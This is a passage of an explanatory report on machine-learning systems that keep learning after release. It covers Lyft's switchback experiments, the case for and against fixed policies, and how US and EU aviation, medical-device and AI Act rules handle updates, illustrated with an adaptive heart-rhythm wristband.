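Feedback loops also make it harder to measure whether learning helps. A company would normally give the new system to a random half of its users and compare the two halves. At Lyft both halves would share the same drivers, so if the new system moved drivers to better places, passengers under the old system would benefit too. Lyft instead used switchback experiments, in which a whole region alternates between the old and new systems. A simplified schedule looks like this:

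| Block of time | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, first | Old (chosen at random) | New |
| Monday, second | New | Old |
| Monday, third | New (chosen at random) | Old |
| Monday, fourth | Old | New |

The second block in each pair used the opposite system from the first, and the second week reversed the first week. Each system ran once in every block of the week, so a busy Friday evening couldn't give either an advantage. After a switch to the new system, most measures took two to three hours to settle because drivers had to move around the city. Blocks therefore had to be longer than four hours to measure the settled state, and the analysts discarded data from around each switch.

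Lyft ran these experiments in all its regions in 2021. The share of requests for which it found no driver fell by 13%, passenger cancellations fell by 3%, and the share of rides with a five-star rating rose by 1%. Using internal models, Lyft estimated the additional revenue at more than $30 million a year.

The design is strong, but the experiment compared the new method with Lyft's earlier matching method, which did not use these estimates of future earnings. It therefore tested the combined effect of looking further ahead and learning in real time. Including a version with the same estimates frozen for a week would have separated the two effects. Switchbacks also miss slow effects, such as drivers leaving the platform over several months, because these carry over from one block to the next.

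### From a monitored service to separate devices

Cursor and Lyft reported their own results, which come from centrally monitored services. These results are good evidence that frequent updates can be practical, but they transfer poorly to devices that learn separately.

Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or about 33 million in a two-hour cycle. A pump monitor that takes one reading an hour would need about 3,800 years to collect that many readings. With so much data, a company can quickly detect a small drop in quality and can release a new version to some users first. Pooling readings from many monitors helps less once each has learned its own weights.

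The services also receive feedback that a pump monitor lacks. A programmer accepts or rejects a suggestion within seconds, and Lyft records whether a driver took a passenger. The companies employ people who can change the reward or switch the learning off, as Lyft did every few hours during its experiments. Errors also do fairly little harm, since a bad suggestion wastes only a moment, while a missed bearing fault can destroy a pump.

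### Which cases reach print

Published cases are also a biased sample. Suppose 20 companies let a product learn in service, 15 give up, and only the five that succeed publish their results. Readers then see five successes in five attempts, although the true rate is one in four. Companies rarely have a reason to publish an abandoned project, and a fault in a separate device may look like an ordinary breakdown to its owner. The clearest failures here became known because they were hard to hide. The X-15 belonged to a public research programme and its pilot died, and Tay posted its messages in public. Jackson and colleagues are an exception, since they described failures that outsiders might never have identified.

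Successful cases also seldom include a suitable comparison. A test of whether learning in service is worth its risks would ideally compare three versions of the same system: one frozen, one with periodic checked updates, and one that learns continuously. No case has all three. The X-15 and the F-15 come closest, with adaptive and non-adaptive control under similar conditions, and both produced mixed results. Case reports are more useful for showing how systems fail, because one well-documented failure proves that such a failure can happen.

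### Whether a fixed policy is safer

In *Position*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) make the strongest case for leaving learning on. They argue that a system should keep learning if it still receives a trustworthy reward after release and its surroundings are too complex for it to have found the best policy (rule for choosing actions) in advance. They give four reasons why a fixed policy loses its value: the system's own actions change its surroundings, the surroundings change on their own, people change the goals, and situations arise that were absent from training.

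They also argue that fixed policies are "not a viably safer alternative", because such policies either degrade unsafely or need human intervention, which has its own risks. This is their response to the objection that a fixed policy is safer because engineers can test it thoroughly before release.

Their evidence includes a simulated pendulum whose joint rusts. One program kept learning how to swing the pendulum upright. The other used frozen copies of the first program's policy, taken every 30,000 steps. Without rust, the later copies did as well as the program that kept learning. With rust, friction grew faster than the copies allowed for, and their performance declined. The experiment shows that updates can be too infrequent, which agrees with the theory for a single drifting number. It tested only one interval between copies, and it measured reward, not whether the pendulum stayed within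 a safety limit.

The service cases support the argument less than they appear to. Cursor Tab and Composer are updated periodically, at very short intervals. Each version of Cursor Tab has fixed weights while it serves users, and the company trains its successor elsewhere, although Behdin and colleagues present it as an agent that never stops learning. A new version of Composer must also pass tests before release. Lyft's system does learn continuously, but the published results of its switchback experiments cover availability, cancellations, ratings and revenue, while Behdin and colleagues describe the experiments as validating safety.

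The need for human intervention doesn't distinguish the two approaches either. Cursor's staff had to correct Composer's reward twice. An early version of Lyft's system made poor matches in many cases because it left out some details of the market. The X-15's engineers had to modify the gain computer before it could fly. Behdin and colleagues recommend monitoring and a fallback policy in case the learner behaves unexpectedly. A fallback only makes sense if a tested policy that has stopped learning is sometimes safer.

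They concede that periodic retraining is a legitimate way to keep learning, but they object that people usually decide when it happens, and people may be slow or may not understand an unfamiliar environment. A device could meet this objection by starting an update itself and still submitting the result to an independent gate for approval.

There isn't always time for a check. During the X-15's re-entry, the air thickened too quickly for anyone to approve each new gain. Even there, engineers could have calculated gains in advance for different conditions and had the controller select among them from air measurements, rather than rely on a single fixed gain. Where that isn't possible, fast learning within fixed limits may be the best option, as on the F-15.

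The pump wears slowly enough for every update to go through a gate first. Its monitor also rarely receives the correct answer, so it lacks the trustworthy reward that Behdin and colleagues base their argument on.

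## What regulators accept as evidence

Regulators usually approve an aircraft system or medical device based on tests of one version. If the weights of its model change afterwards, those tests no longer describe the version in use. Aviation authorities avoid this problem for now by accepting only frozen models. The US Food and Drug Administration and the European Union's AI Act allow some later changes if the manufacturer describes them before the product goes on sale.

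### Learned and learning AI in American aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies civil aircraft in the United States. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls models that stay fixed during operation "learned AI" and models that keep changing during operation "learning AI". The distinction depends on whether the designer directly controls the algorithm, not on which chip does the training. If an aircraft's computer calculated new weights overnight but did not use them until engineers had tested them, the model would probably still count as learned AI, although the definition is written for offline training.

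Even a frozen network is hard to certify by the usual methods. Engineers normally divide the requirements for an aircraft into requirements for each system and part, so they can trace any piece of software back to its purpose. Nobody can trace a network's thousands of weights this way. The FAA and NASA are therefore exploring a framework based on three properties. "Intent" means that the designer has correctly defined what the system should do, "correctness" means that the system does it under foreseeable conditions, and "innocuity" means that nothing else in the system causes unacceptable harm. The FAA considers innocuity the hardest to show. Tests can confirm that a network recognises a runway, but they can't cover everything else it might do.

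For learned AI, the designer provides this evidence before the model enters service and has to consider every condition the product will encounter in its lifetime. The manufacturer then monitors the model in use and can train a new version on the data it collects, but each new version has to go through safety assurance again, which limits how often the manufacturer can update the model.

Learning AI can't follow this route because its versions change too often for anyone to qualify each one. The FAA concludes that the evidence must cover the learning itself. Either the operating environment has to keep the system safe, or the learning process has to include its own safety checks. New regulations might require active monitoring or repeated certification. The FAA warns in its roadmap that learning systems may adapt in ways that degrade performance, "ultimately weakening their original safety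 profile". It gives no accident data, but the X-15 had the same problem when its gains drifted too high while the plane flew smoothly.

The FAA has given learning AI low priority. It thought methods for assuring highly critical learned systems might be ready in three to five years, but expected work on learning systems to remain at the discovery stage for more than three years. None of the dated milestones in its roadmap is for learning AI.

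Runtime assurance, one of the planned research topics, would help with either kind. A separate monitor checks the system's output, and a backup takes over if the output goes outside set limits. The FAA asks why the backup isn't the primary system if it can guarantee safe performance. A reasonable answer is that a simple backup may be safe but less capable, for example if it can only hold the aircraft level. The designer then has to show that the monitor will always switch over early enough for the backup to recover the aircraft.

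The FAA is more open to learning on the ground. The roadmap describes maintenance systems that compare a real component with a simulated one and indicate that repairs are needed when the two diverge. It suggests that AI could improve the comparison, particularly if the system is allowed to learn over time. The pump monitor works in a similar way. A monitor on the ground that learned to accept wear as normal could still endanger a flight.

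The 2024 roadmap still appears to be the current edition. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a research report from June 2026, evaluates methods for verifying AI, but it covers work that ended in September 2024 and doesn't replace the roadmap's policy.

### Frozen models in European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) states the same position more firmly. Its concept paper of March 2024 limits its guidance to models that are "frozen" at the time of approval and excludes online learning, its term for learning in operation. EASA also restricts the use of frozen models. Aviation engineers grade software from A to E by how much harm a failure could do. For models trained on labelled data, EASA will initially refuse AI components at levels A and B, the two most critical. For models trained without labels,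 it will accept only level D at first, because the methods for showing that such models work on new data are less mature.

The concept paper is guidance, but EASA's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, also identify it as the basis for new rules. The agency published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA explains that under the proposal "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments". Manufacturers would train offline and introduce new versions through a controlled and documented process. They would also have to define measurable performance indicators, watch for deviations in service and keep traceable records. None of this is binding yet, as a second proposal will connect these general requirements to existing aviation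 rules.

EASA describes the ban on learning in operation as a deliberate limit for now. In June 2026 it released another draft of its concept paper, adding reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. EASA's announcement (2026) does not mention learning in operation, and adding reinforcement learning doesn't imply that EASA will allow it, since engineers can train a model by trial and error in a simulator and freeze it before approval.

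*FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety* (Pham, 2024) explains that the two authorities want to accept each other's design approvals. A manufacturer that wants to sell on both sides of the Atlantic therefore has little reason to build a learning system for only one side.

### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. A manufacturer that wants to change a device significantly normally has to apply again. A predetermined change control plan lets it get approval for specified changes as part of the original application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan for an AI device contain three parts:

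- a description of the planned changes
- the method for developing, testing and installing them, called the modification protocol
- an assessment of their impact on benefits and risks

The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without applying again, but has to follow the protocol. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises clients to implement the changes exactly as planned. The ordinary rules apply to any change outside the plan, and may require a new application.

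The FDA's approach has been fairly stable. It issued draft guidance in April 2023, a final version in December 2024 and the current version in August 2025. In *Small Change*, Baumhardt (2025) found that the 2024 version kept nearly the same types of change and the same required parts as the draft. The most noticeable difference was a wider title, which covered all AI instead of only machine learning.

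The protocol matters most for safety. It covers how the manufacturer collects data, retrains the model, evaluates the result and delivers the update. The manufacturer sets the pass mark before it knows how the new version will perform, so it can't lower the mark to fit the result.

Plans can include changes that are installed automatically or that differ between hospitals or patients. A plan could therefore cover on-chip learning in principle, but the manufacturer has to show that the protocol controls every version the device might produce. In 2019 the FDA described the AI devices it had authorised until then as typically "locked". It is unclear whether any cleared device has since used a plan to retrain itself automatically for each owner, so the existence of this route doesn't show that a learning device has met its requirements.

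### A heart monitor that adapts to its owner

The pump monitor's medical counterpart could be a wristband that checks for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Suppose it scores the heartbeat's irregularity from 0 to 1 and alerts the owner when the score reaches 0.60. Some owners have harmless extra beats that trigger false alerts, so the manufacturer wants the threshold to adapt to each person.

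The description of changes might let the software move the threshold within the range 0.50 to 0.70, by at most 0.02 a week, and change nothing else. A threshold of 0.75, a search for a different heart condition, or use on children would fall outside the plan.

The protocol then has to show that every permitted threshold is safe. For a single threshold, the manufacturer needs to test only the two ends of the range, because raising the threshold can only remove alerts and lowering it can only add them. Suppose that at 0.70 the wristband detects atrial fibrillation in 950 of 1,000 patients who have it, and at 0.50 it gives false alerts to 60 of 1,000 people who don't. These results show, with 95% confidence for each, that the detection rate stays above 93% and the false-alert rate below 8% at every permitted setting. These limits apply to all owners together, however many devices the manufacturer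 sells. Certified regions extend the same idea to many weights.

An average can still hide a dangerous change for one person. If an owner's episodes score 0.65, the wristband detects them at the factory setting but misses them all if the threshold rises to 0.70. The protocol could require the device to store every confirmed episode and never raise the threshold above their lowest score. This would protect owners with a confirmed episode, but not those still waiting for a first diagnosis.

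The labels can also push the threshold upward if clinicians review only the recordings that caused alerts. If each false alert raises the threshold by 0.02, five false alerts in separate weeks move it from 0.60 to 0.70. A missed episode causes no alert, so no clinician sees it and nothing brings the threshold back down. The manufacturer could also send clinicians one randomly chosen recording a week. If an owner is in atrial fibrillation 1% of the time, a year of these recordings has only a 41% chance of including an episode. Random checks are therefore useful, but the upper limit on the threshold provides most of the protection.

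The impact assessment has to consider the changes together as well as separately. Suppose the plan also allows a new noise filter, which lowers every score by 0.03. An episode that scored 0.72 now scores 0.69, so the wristband still detects it at the factory threshold but misses it at a threshold of 0.70. The manufacturer therefore has to repeat the tests at both ends of the range with the new filter, even if the filter performed well on its own.

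Retraining the network's weights for each owner would be much harder to justify, because the manufacturer couldn't test the two ends of a range. It would need a certified region or a separate test on every device.

### Continued learning under the AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has rules for systems that keep learning after they go on sale. Its strictest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include AI in some products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices, and AI safety components in services such as the water supply. A pump monitor could therefore be high-risk at a water utility but probably not in a dairy.

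Article 15 covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. Developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn must eliminate the risk of such loops or reduce it as far as possible, and must address any that remain. The wristband's threshold is an example, because its alerts determine which recordings clinicians label. The article sets no numerical limit, so developers have to decide how much reduction is enough and justify that decision.

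Article 43 normally requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification. For a system that continues to learn, however, a change does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plan, except that for safety components in the water supply, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so the company that designed the pump monitor's learning rule would also decide whether the permitted changes were acceptable.

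These duties don't apply yet, so there is no record of how well the provisions on continued learning work in practice. The duties were due to start in August 2026 for systems in listed areas of use, such as the water supply, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

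Aircraft are regulated separately. EASA's 2025 proposal would forbid systems from continuing to learn for now, although the Act it responds to expects some systems to do so. EASA wrote the proposal in response to the section of the Act that contains Article 15, and Article 43 is in a different section.

### What the regimes ask for

The regimes differ most in whether they examine each new version or the procedure that produces it.

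| Safeguard | US aviation | EU aviation (proposed) | US medical devices | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds fixed in advance | Expected operating conditions | Operational domain; limits on criticality | Listed changes | Predetermined changes in the documentation |
| Tests before a change | Safety assurance of each version | Controlled change process | Tests in the authorised protocol | Set by the provider's documented method |
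| Records | Evidence for each version | Traceable records | Results under the protocol | Automatic event logs |
| Monitoring in use | Continued safety programme | Performance indicators | Monitoring in the plan | Monitoring plan after sale |
| Way back | Backup systems under study | Human override in some systems | Failed changes stay out | Human stop; correction or recall |

Approving a procedure saves regulators a lot of work when a product changes often. But it requires more trust in the manufacturer, because a mistake in the procedure affects every version that passes through it. For the wristband, a procedure that tested only the factory threshold would let through every harmful setting near 0.70.

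Restoring a device's last approved weights needs more attention than it gets in the texts. It is different from stopping, overriding or recalling the device. If a heart monitor is switched off, its owner gets no warnings, but rolling it back to the approved version would keep the warnings going.

Devices that learn separately also need their own records, because a version number no longer identifies the model in each unit. The wristband could log each accepted change with its date, test result and cause. This would take little memory if the change was to a threshold, but much more if it was a retrained network.

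### Products that degrade while they wait

The main objection to approving only frozen models is that a product can stay in use as its performance declines. Approval is based on performance at one time, but a sensor can age or its owner's health can change while the weights stay the same. Pittorino and Roveri's case against static deployment applies here. Regulators are aware of the problem. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggests asking applicants how they will detect and manage data drift and declining performance after deployment.

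The usual reply is to approve periodic updates. Whether they are enough depends on how quickly the product gets worse and how long an update takes. Suppose the wristband detects 95% of episodes when new, and its owners need it to detect at least 93%. Each retraining restores detection to 95% for the conditions at the time its data were collected. If detection then falls by 0.2 percentage points a month, the data behind the model can be at most ten months old.

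That limit has to cover both the delay before an update is installed and the time until the next one replaces it. If testing takes one month and a new application takes another five, the data are six months old at installation, so updates can be at most four months apart. With a predetermined plan, the data are only one month old at installation, so updates can be up to nine months apart.

If detection falls by 0.5 points a month, the data can be at most four months old. A new application for each update is then always too slow, but a plan still works with an update every three months. If detection falls by 2.5 points a month, even the plan is too slow, because the product drops below the limit before the one-month test is over. The manufacturer would then have to allow faster adaptation within tested bounds, improve the sensor or withdraw the product.

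Central updates also work best when all devices change in the same way. A new version can correct for a sensor that ages similarly in every wristband, but not for one owner's new medication. An approved range for personal settings can help with individual changes, as long as the adjustment needed stays within that range.

Finally, permission to update doesn't guarantee updates. A manufacturer may stop supporting an old model or go out of business, and people may then keep wearing the frozen version for years. Regulators could reduce this risk by making approvals expire unless the product passes a test on recent data. The FAA's idea of recurrent certification for learning systems would suit frozen systems in changing conditions just as well.
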